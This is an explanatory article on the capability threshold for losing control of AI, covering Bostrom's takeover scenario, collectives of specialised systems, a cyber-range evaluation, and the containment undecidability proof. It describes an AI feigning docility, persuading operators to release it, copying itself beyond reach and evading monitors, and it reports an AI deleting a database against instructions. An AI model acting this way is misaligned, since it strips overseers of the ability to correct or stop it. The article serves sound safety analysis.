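# The capability threshold for losing control of AI, and whether many specialised systems could cross it together

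## What it means to lose control of an AI system

Losing control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that humans can no longer correct, limit or stop what it does, either temporarily or permanently. Many researchers expect this to become possible once a system is capable enough. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a given danger becomes possible or a given safeguard stops being enough. Researchers disagree about where the threshold for losing control lies, and about whether several systems that are each too weak to cross it alone could do so by working together.

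Controlling a machine requires noticing what it is doing, working out a correction and making that correction take effect, if necessary by stopping the machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, using terms from cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things. An operator is not in control if any step fails, for example if they have a working off switch but don't know that anything is wrong, or see the fault but cannot reach the switch. The controller also needs enough speed, reach and choice of action to cope with whatever happens, a condition known in cybernetics as requisite variety.

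Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control to AI with very modest capabilities. When AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the judges lose some control over the outcome, even though no AI system has gained any. The point is fair, but it concerns people's control over their own affairs. The threshold question is narrower and concerns a particular system or group of systems that nobody can correct or stop.

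### Turing, Wiener and Good

People have worried about losing control of machines for nearly as long as there have been electronic computers. In a 1951 talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing pointed to the same idea in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a BBC script from the same year as the talk, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing considered a milder case, in which people keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he wrote, humanity would feel "greatly humbled". In both texts the threshold is a machine that thinks better than people do, beyond which people would be humbled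 and might also lose control.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, put the level much lower. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people lose control when they can no longer intervene in time, and that a machine's speed alone can cause this, "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". He gave the example of a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall. He also compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but send back no information about the position of the limbs, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, people who are able to switch a machine off may learn too late that they should have.

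Wiener's evidence was limited to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. These programs could do nothing except play checkers, so a machine can escape its maker's full control, in Wiener's sense, within a single narrow task. This loss of control is mild, since a programmer who cannot foresee the next move can still turn the program off.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Irving John Good (1965), sets a much higher threshold. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would keep control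 only if the machine were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His argument shows that the first such machine could design a better one, but progress would eventually stall if each further improvement were much harder than the last. Later writers call a machine of roughly this kind a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added a different threshold, the "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition in the world.

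### Degrees of loss of control

In 2025 an AI coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Whether that was a loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models applies the term when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The incident fits this definition because people could not reliably direct the system. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this stricter definition to limit emergency planning to catastrophes.

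Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, tried to sort such cases by degree in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They use two measures. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI system from doing more and by halting what it has already started.

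Deviation is the lowest level, causing limited harm that is easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, though people can manage it with great effort and expense. One example is CyberChain Reaction, a scenario that Kalra and Boudreaux published in 2025. In it, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people finally take the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible. Human extinction is an example, because nobody would be left to regain control.

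Stix and colleagues count only bounded and strict cases as loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. They classed eight of these as bounded, four as strict and none as deviation. This supports excluding deviation less than it appears to, because people who write scenarios about AI seldom describe small accidents. Lacking a better measure, the team also used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so the plotted scenarios cannot be used to distinguish brief disasters from lasting ones.

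The degrees are still useful as vocabulary. An AI system needs very little ability to cause a deviation, and systems already on the market have enough. Loss of control in the strict degree might require an enormous amount of ability. A claim about the threshold for losing control therefore means little unless it specifies the degree.

People can also lose control of an AI system gradually, with no single event that marks the loss. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, report a distinction between active loss, in which the AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop overseeing it meaningfully. Passive loss can occur even if the system isn't especially capable, as long as people have come to rely on it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, think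 loss of control will most likely be gradual, and propose warning levels from 0 to 5, modelled on those used by intelligence agencies. At level 1, signs such as deception or attempts to avoid shutdown appear only in research and controlled tests. At level 3 they form consistent patterns across several real deployments, and at level 5 corrections no longer work. Levels below 5 are mostly based on evidence, whereas the Apollo scale is based on damage.

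### What a threshold tells and what the word can mean

A capability threshold concerns what a system could do, whether or not it would do it. Stix and colleagues distinguish capabilities, the behaviour a system can produce under ideal conditions and with ample resources, from propensities, the behaviour it tends to show in ordinary use. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to burgle houses but may have no propensity to do so. Whether an AI system uses its capabilities against its operators depends partly on the goals it acquired in training, and high intelligence may not guarantee that those goals are good.

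A system needs access as well as ability to cause loss of control. One that writes persuasive emails, for example, can't persuade anyone until someone connects it to a mail server. Stix and colleagues use the phrase "state of vulnerability" for a world in which some AI system has, or could get, both the ability and the access to cause loss of control. Loss of control then requires only a trigger, which could be either goals that conflict with human intentions or a malfunction.

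It is hard to say how close existing systems are to having the capabilities that loss of control would require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts current systems below that level, but notes that in certain scenarios they already use their limited abilities to undermine control. It appeared in August and bases that judgement on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which dates from February, a long time ago in this field. In that report, Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess what level of capability makes a model likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures. They added that even if such levels were agreed, capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well, so nobody could be sure when a system had crossed one. The available tests do little to resolve this, since *Assessing the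 Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that many evaluations report performance scores without linking them to loss of control.

Part of the trouble is the word "threshold", which writers use for three different things.

A capability threshold can mean a point where a small increase in capability causes a sharp jump. In a lump of uranium below the critical mass, each splitting atom sets off on average fewer than one further split, and the reaction dies out. Slightly above that mass, the average exceeds one and the reaction grows by itself. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, follows the same pattern. If AI has such a threshold, the last small step before it may look as harmless as the earlier ones.

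A threshold can also be a point on a smooth curve, where one steadily rising quantity overtakes another. In Wiener's example of the driver, the car's stopping distance grows smoothly with speed until it exceeds the distance to the wall. The car behaves no differently at that point, but braking can no longer stop it in time. People who can measure both distances can watch the margin shrink.

A threshold can also be a convention, like the voting age, which may be more or less useful but can't be proved wrong by experiment. Stix and colleagues drew such a line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They took the figure from a 2011 United States government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation. That assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion of damage, but set the minimum for a flood or an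 earthquake at $100 million. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios with a cost estimate would cost about $30 billion, so using the lower figure would not have changed how any of them were classified.

The older literature mostly assumed that a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces this view and contrasts it with newer work that treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Both views can be right, because a smooth rise in ability may still end in a sudden change in what people can do about it.

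### Specialised systems, general systems and collectives

A specialised system performs well only on a limited range of tasks, as Wiener's checkers programs did. A general system performs well on most kinds of cognitive task. Either kind can be an agent, which is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, an agent could book a train journey, while a simpler program would only list the trains. A collective is a group of AI systems that produce joint results by exchanging information or work.

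A group can gain strength by combining members with different skills or by adding more members with the same skills, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a kitchen has to serve a wedding dinner for 200 guests at seven o'clock. It could hire a specialist for each part of the menu, such as a baker who can only bake and a fish cook who can only cook fish. None of them could produce the dinner alone, even with a month to do it, but together they can if a head chef divides the work and brings the dishes together. An AI system that plays this role, by splitting a task, assigning the parts to other systems and combining their results, is called an orchestrator. The kitchen could instead hire twenty identical all-round cooks. Any one of them could make every dish but would need days to make enough for all the guests, while twenty working together could finish by seven.

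A group of AI systems with complementary specialties can do things that no member can do alone. A group of copies of one generalist system works faster and produces more, which amounts to a new ability only when the task has a deadline. Testing the specialists one at a time will not reveal everything the group can do, whereas testing one copy reveals the group's skills but not its scale. Removing a specialist whose skill is essential to the task stops the group from completing it. Removing one copy has little effect on the others, but if the copies all learned the same flaw, they will all make the same mistake.

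Real collectives often combine copying with specialisation, because operators can give copies of one general model different instructions and tools and have them divide the work like specialists. Complementarity is also the idea behind the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents.

Good (1962) predicted in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that machines would communicate so as to act as one, without relying on speech, which is slow and holds back human committees. If they were linked closely enough, whether they were several machines or one would become "a matter of definition". Good also expected the first American and first Russian machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join up.

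How a definition of loss of control counts systems matters because a collective may cross a capability threshold even if each of its members falls below it. The wording in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers "one or more general-purpose AI systems", so it includes twenty copies of a general-purpose system but, read literally, excludes a collective made up entirely of specialised systems.

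Engineers in safety-critical industries have long worked with the idea that a system can be dangerous even when none of its parts is. Barrett and colleagues apply a method from these industries. It treats accidents as failures of control across the whole system and allows for hazards that arise while every component behaves as intended. They analyse only a simple arrangement with a single controller, and leave systems with several AI agents and systems with no single controller to future work.

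## Bostrom's threshold: enough advantage to overcome all opposition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) places the danger point far above the ability of any single human. He argues that if one machine went through Good's intelligence explosion before any other, the machine, or whoever directed it, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination".

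### From self-improvement to power

Bostrom describes the growth of a machine's intelligence, $I$, with a simple equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

Here $O$ is "optimisation power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", or how hard the machine is to improve. The effort comes from the project's staff, the wider world (chip designers, for example) and the machine itself. At first the machine contributes almost nothing. The crossover is the point at which it contributes more than the staff and the wider world combined. From then on, every gain in intelligence adds substantially to the effort that produces the next gain.

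Growth after the crossover depends on $R$. If $R$ stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers a case where $R$ falls as the machine improves. Before the machine helps with its own design, steady outside effort doubles its capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The formula reaches infinity at month 18, when outside effort alone would have doubled capability only once. No physical machine could follow the formula all the way to infinity. More importantly, the example assumes that improvements keep getting easier, and Bostrom admits that nobody knows how $R$ behaves near the human level. If $R$ rose faster than intelligence did, growth would slow even after the crossover.

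Fast growth matters because rivals are usually close behind. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century races for technologies such as the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the second country succeeded between one month and five years after the first. Suppose two AI projects are six months apart, and a machine needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach a level far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. When the leading machine reaches that level, its rival is still three months short of the crossover, so a lead of only six months is decisive.

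Companies and governments also tend to lose their leads because their people change jobs, take bribes and give away secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own, so its lead might last longer. The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, expects capability to stay dispersed among many competitors, which would prevent anyone from getting a decisive lead.

A machine with a lead in intelligence still has to turn it into power over people. Bostrom lists six abilities that would let it do this: improving intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. He calls one of these a "superpower" only if the machine far outdoes everyone else at it. In hacking, for example, it has to outdo the security experts who defend its targets, and in technology research, the rest of civilisation combined.

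The machine does not need all six abilities at the start. If it is good enough at improving intelligence, it can give itself the other five. If it is a good enough strategist, it can arrange for human programmers to improve it. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do now, from its indirect reach, which includes everything it could do with the tools and skills it can develop. A machine with very uneven abilities can therefore have an enormous indirect reach.

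In Bostrom's takeover scenario, programmers make most of the improvements to the machine until it passes the crossover and begins to improve itself. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be docile and, if necessary, persuading people to release it from an isolated computer. It acts openly only once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. During the secret stage, the operators may still have a working off switch but see no reason to use it, which is the failure of feedback that Wiener described.

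The argument that greater intelligence brings power rests largely on a comparison with other animals. Human mental faculties go only slightly beyond those of other apes, yet humans dominate the planet. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, objected that brains had already grown far more before humans appeared, without any such gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the guide's online discussion suggested that humans may owe their power less to general intelligence than to being good at storing and passing on knowledge. If so, AI systems that exchange knowledge well could become powerful even if none of them is a genius, and Bostrom's focus on a single brilliant machine would be misplaced.

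People can lose control of a system that has no decisive strategic advantage. A system that has copied itself onto more computers than anyone can find may be impossible to stop, even if it could never defeat an army. Bostrom's threshold therefore works best as an upper limit. People can still keep control of a system beyond it, but only if the system goes on accepting their corrections, because nobody could force it to.

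### The sustainability threshold

Bostrom also defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", which is easy to mistake for the level at which people lose control. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government or a single dominant AI. "Wise" here means patient and alert to existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

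A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if and only if a wise system that had them could colonise and re-engineer a large part of the reachable universe, provided that it faced no intelligent opposition or competition. The last condition makes the threshold surprisingly low. According to Bostrom, humanity is already above it. With today's technology, a patient and united humanity could postpone dangerous inventions, improve its education and institutions, and eventually reach the stars, but humanity lacks that patience and unity. Bostrom suggests that people with stone axes and fire may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, since they already had an excellent chance of surviving to the present.

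Stone Age hunters could pass this threshold, so it does not mark the point at which a machine escapes human control. An AI system could comfortably exceed it and still be shut down by a technician who cuts the power. But the threshold does show that the ability a system needs depends heavily on whether it faces opposition. Without opponents, its initial ability hardly matters because it can take its time and acquire whatever it lacks, whereas a system with opponents has to surpass them before they can stop it.

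### Superintelligence as a group

Bostrom describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than chimpanzees. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains.

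Collective superintelligence is part of the answer to whether many systems could cross the threshold together, because a group can pass a level that none of its members comes near. Bostrom illustrates this with MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times Earth's population. If one person in every ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. MegaEarth as a whole would count as superintelligent, even though none of them is cleverer than Newton.

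MegaEarth gains its power mainly from numbers. Its people specialise, and Bostrom says collectives are especially good at tasks that need many different perspectives and skills, but each of them has a general human mind. So the example is little help in judging whether systems that can each do only one thing could together be superintelligent, although Bostrom's definition does not rule it out.

Collectives also do best on work that people can divide into parts and check separately, such as building a space shuttle. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, and suspects that some kinds of strategic thinking are similarly hard to divide. He thinks a collective could conceivably have the superpower of earning money but not that of strategy. Such a group might dominate the world economy and still lose to opponents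 who planned better. It could also be reckless, for instance growing explosively without precautions and then collapsing.

These limits are less reassuring for two reasons. First, each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so a collective that was weak at strategy could use its other strengths to create a better strategist. Second, software can cooperate more closely than people can. Copies of one program can share a single goal, which avoids many of the conflicts that slow down human organisations. If they also store memories in a common format, a billion copies could update each other every hour with what each has learned. Bostrom thinks a collective that became integrated enough could turn into a single mind and be a quality superintelligence.

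### Losing control without a sharp threshold

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, divides the loss of control into two transitions, neither of them sharp. Gardels quotes him from a 2026 podcast in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. At the loss-of-control transition, AI systems become capable enough to achieve whatever objectives they have, and "we no longer have a say in what happens". The earlier transition is harder to notice. It comes when the time left before AI reaches that level is shorter than the time people need to work out how to keep such systems under control.

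Suppose AI is 15 years away from the loss-of-control level and a solution is 10 years away, leaving a margin of five years. If both efforts keep to schedule, a year later the figures are 14 and 9, and the margin is still five years. The earlier transition, when this margin runs out, therefore happens only if AI development speeds up or work on control falls behind. Russell blames competition for the latter, since companies put their effort into the next model for fear of being overtaken. When the margin runs out, every existing system may still be obeying its operators. Unlike the loss of control itself, this transition is reversible, because people can restore the margin by slowing AI development.

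Russell reports that most of the people he talks to believe the earlier transition has already happened. This is an informal poll, and nobody can measure the two durations it concerns. Gardels, writing just after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, presents Russell as believing that AI has now crossed the loss-of-control threshold as well. Yet in the passage Gardels quotes about the earlier transition, Russell refers to the time "before that loss-of-control transition happens".

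One hope is that AI systems will do much of the work of controlling other AI systems, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that oversight by weaker systems succeeds less often as the capability gap widens. The gap can also widen without an intelligence explosion, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows with a mathematical model in which AI labour is split between improving AI, whose capability is $A$, and improving oversight. In one worked example, the share of labour that goes into improving AI shrinks as $1/\sqrt{A}$, so nine-tenths of the labour goes into oversight by the time AI is 100 times as capable as at the start. This shift is just enough to turn runaway growth into ordinary exponential growth.

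Oversight still falls behind. The example assumes that each advance in oversight makes the next one much harder, so $S$ grows only about as fast as the square root of $A$. In the long run, a hundredfold increase in AI capability brings roughly a tenfold increase in oversight. How worrying this is depends on how much oversight is needed. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, so $S$ might not have to keep up with $A$, and the paper presents the ratio between them as a modelling assumption. Still, the example gives a possible mechanism for Russell's earlier transition, in which heavy spending on control does not help enough because the research gets too hard.

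Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think sharp thresholds are likely but say their argument does not depend on one. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet gradual growth produced a huge gap in ability. This resembles the comparison that Davis criticised in Bostrom, and it shows at most that such a jump can happen.

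Their main argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humanity. They expect this because they see nothing special about the human level. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2024 statement *The Problem* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human in three days. The statement also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

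Yudkowsky and Soares thus keep the idea of a threshold without requiring it to be sharp. They expect disaster once AI surpasses humanity, whether it gets there by a leap or by small steps. But because there might be a sudden jump, they think it is too risky to wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything before acting, as very little time might then be left.

### Ability has no single scale

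All these accounts describe capability as a level, as if it could be measured on a single scale like temperature. Bostrom doubts that any familiar scale would work for a superintelligence. If we knew that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we still wouldn't know what it could do, and it might be good at nothing except intelligence tests. MIRI expects weaker AI systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". If one system is better at chemistry and another at persuasion, there may be no fact about which is closer to the threshold.

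Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turned this worry into a theorem. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Take a finite list of tasks on which a system has scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ between 0 and 1. A task mix gives each task a weight $\mu_j$, and the weights add up to 1. Majumdar asks what average score the system is guaranteed to reach whatever the mix, and proves that

$$\min_{\mu} \sum_{j} \mu_j s_j = \min_{j} s_j$$

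A system's guaranteed score, whatever the mix of tasks, is its score on its worst task. This is because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is on the worst task. For example, a system that scores 0.95 at hacking, 0.90 at persuasion and 0.10 at long-term planning averages 0.65 on an equal mix, but scores 0.10 on a mix that consists only of planning. Majumdar concludes that nobody can meaningfully call a system general without naming the task mix.

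Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI, but the proof does not support this. Majumdar's definition allows a system to fail on a certain share of tasks, say 5%. The proof works only for changes that move more than that share of the weight onto tasks the system fails. A system that almost never fails on the original mix can still be an AGI after a smaller change.

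The theorem rules out a single capability score that settles every question, but there can still be a capability threshold, because a guarantee over all task mixes is the wrong measure of danger. An employer who needs a system to handle whatever comes up should care about its worst task, but a system working against its operators can choose its tasks and will avoid the ones it does badly. If it can escape by hacking alone, its poor planning may not protect anyone. Some escape routes need several skills, and the system is then limited by the weakest of them. The danger therefore depends on how capable the system is on the best route open to it. Bostrom's list of six abilities works much the same way, since several different subsets are enough to obtain the rest. The threshold is then a boundary that a system can cross in more than one place, which makes it harder to test for.

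The same theorem illustrates how specialised systems can combine. Imagine three systems, each of which scores 0.9 on its own specialty and 0.05 on the other two, so each has a guaranteed score of 0.05. If an orchestrator always passes a task to the right specialist, the group has a guaranteed score of 0.9. Twenty copies of one specialist would still have a guaranteed score of 0.05, however well they cooperated. The calculation assumes that one specialist can complete each task alone and that the orchestrator makes no mistakes. Real tasks often mix specialties, and passing work between systems loses information.

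### The level depends on the defenders

Bostrom's threshold is enough advantage to overcome all opposition, so the capability an AI needs to reach it depends on how strong the opposition is. An AI could cross the threshold without changing if the opposition became weaker. This makes it doubtful that any level of capability is dangerous in itself.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, could take over a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether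 it would succeed against a well-defended network.

Suppose a regulator considers a model too dangerous if it takes over such a network in at least one attempt in ten. Mythos Preview is well above that limit on the undefended network, where it succeeds in three attempts in ten. Suppose the network also had a security team with a 5% chance (invented for this example) of noticing each step, and the team threw the attacker out as soon as it noticed one. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%. If nothing else changed, the success rate would fall to $0.3 \times 0.19$, or about 6%, putting the model below the limit even though its abilities were the same.

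Running more copies of the model could put it above the line again. If 20 copies each attacked a different network defended in this way, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%. In practice the results would probably not be independent, because a defence that stops one copy may stop them all. Still, even a line drawn for a single attack is a poor guide to what a model can do when someone runs it many times.

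The idea of a threshold is still useful, even though where it lies depends on the defences a system faces. Bostrom accepts that an agent's power depends on its rivals, and builds this into his definition of a superpower. A statement about a threshold therefore has to specify the defences, just as a statement about losing control has to specify how much control is lost. For a decisive strategic advantage, the defences are those of the whole world, so no laboratory test can establish directly that a system has such an advantage. Tests can only measure parts of it against particular opponents.

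The defences also change over time, and AI may be both strengthening and weakening them. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the research group EleutherAI, models this contest. In the model, humans and cooperative AI systems build more AI and occasionally produce uncooperative systems by accident. They also develop monitoring technology that finds misbehaviour so people can fix it. The uncooperative systems produce more of their own kind and get better at evading the monitors.

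Whether people keep control in this model depends on which side advances faster, and the same growth in AI can lead to either result. With EleutherAI's best estimates, uncooperative systems end up doing about a quarter of all AI labour, and small changes to those estimates produce a complete takeover. Several of the inputs are very uncertain, so the one-quarter figure is a weak forecast. EleutherAI considers the most important question to be what happens once misbehaving systems, which today cannot last without human help, can sustain themselves.

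## The 2021 proof that no program can contain every superintelligence

Bostrom's threshold depends on the defences a system faces, so better defences could in principle always raise it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued that one defence, checking in advance what a system will do, has a limit that no effort can remove. They proved that no computer program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will harm humans. The Max Planck Society announced in a press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". The proof is sound, but it establishes much less than that.

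### The halting problem

The proof builds on a 1936 result of Alan Turing's. Some programs halt, meaning they finish, such as one that adds two numbers and prints the sum. Others run forever, such as one that keeps counting upwards. The halting problem is to write a program that takes any program and any input and works out, in a finite time, whether that program will halt on that input. Running the program isn't enough, because if it is still going after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

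Turing proved that nobody can write such a halting checker. If somebody had one, they could write a second program, Contrary, that runs the checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Contrary loops forever if the checker predicts it will halt, and halts at once if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is therefore wrong about Contrary, and the same method works against any other checker.

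Computer scientists call a problem of this kind undecidable, meaning that no single method can solve it for every program. Particular cases can still be easy, and anyone can see that the adding program halts.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a program that could always detect harm could also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose someone has written a program, Harm, that always correctly decides whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans.
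2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: first run T on I, then do something that harms humans.
4. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to the second instruction and does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. If the result is "harmful", T halts on I. If it is "harmless", T runs forever.
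6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

The proof does not depend on what counts as harm. If the second instruction played the national anthem, the same steps would prove that no program can always determine which programs will play the anthem.

The proof so far is about all programs, but a superintelligence is one program. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), that its input may contain any such program, and that it has at least one harmful action available. Choosing the input then amounts to choosing the program, so no checker can be right about every input even for this one machine. They define a containment strategy as one that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it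 act otherwise, and they conclude that containment in this sense is impossible to compute.

### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper's second result is that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it is superintelligent. It relies on Rice's theorem, from 1953, under which no program can always tell which programs have a given property of input-output behaviour, unless all of them have it or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues warn that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". That would be a problem for any capability threshold, since no automatic test could tell in every case whether a system had crossed it.

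Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that intelligence may depend on more than input and output. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. A programmer can slow any program down with pointless loops without changing its answers, so two programs with identical answers could differ in intelligence. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that can differ between such programs. These properties may still be undecidable for other reasons, and Fox regards the question as open.

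Fox raises a similar objection to the containment result. A machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, but anyone watching the memory would still learn the secret. Containment would then also depend on more than the output. This is a good reason not to rely on Rice's theorem, but the HaltHarm argument does not use that theorem.

### Proving particular programs safe

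The main reply to the paper was *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in February 2021. It points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers need to understand particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct.

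Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They say that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program does what it should, works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would take the state of the world as its input, and they consider the existing techniques "unusable at this grand scale". They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement that does not follow from the theorem.

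"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" uses busy beavers to argue that a superintelligence must be hard to predict, since even tiny machines are. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before halting, and no program can identify the busy beavers of every size. The best machine then known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps before halting, and there were about 40 others that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people can solve particular cases.

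CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since engineers could build one that doesn't. That would limit what the system could do, because today's AI agents often write and run their own code. But a designer could let an agent run only programs that are guaranteed to stop within a fixed number of steps.

### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

A gatekeeper can block every harmful program, as long as the definition of harm is right and it is allowed to refuse some safe programs. It runs only programs that come with a proof of safety. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and always finishes.

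The theorem does imply that the gatekeeper must turn away some harmless programs, which is enough to make it fail the paper's definition of containment. The best achievable result, according to the paper, is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". All of these errors can be false alarms, so no harmful program has to get through. How much usefulness is lost depends on how many useful programs people can prove safe.

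Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest getting more programs past such a gatekeeper by building AI systems from parts that already have safety proofs. In one version, a second program, the judge, checks every output of an AI model and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The final output always satisfies the judge, provided that the model always finishes, but the hard part is writing a judge that recognises harm.

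The guarantee can also fail if a programmer turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The loop may never end, and the judge checks each output separately, so it could miss outputs that are harmless individually but harmful together. Melo and colleagues recommend limiting the total number of steps, which makes the loop end but doesn't address the combined harm.

### Finite machines

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with $M$ bits of memory has only $2^M$ possible states. If it runs on a fixed input for more than $2^M$ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. So a checker could, in principle, always determine whether a real computer will halt.

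In practice this helps very little, because even a megabit of memory, far less than a phone has, allows $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. A deadline is more useful. A checker can simulate a program's next billion steps and always find out whether it will reach a harmful instruction within them. Melo and colleagues take this approach and suggest about $2^{80}$ steps as a workable limit.

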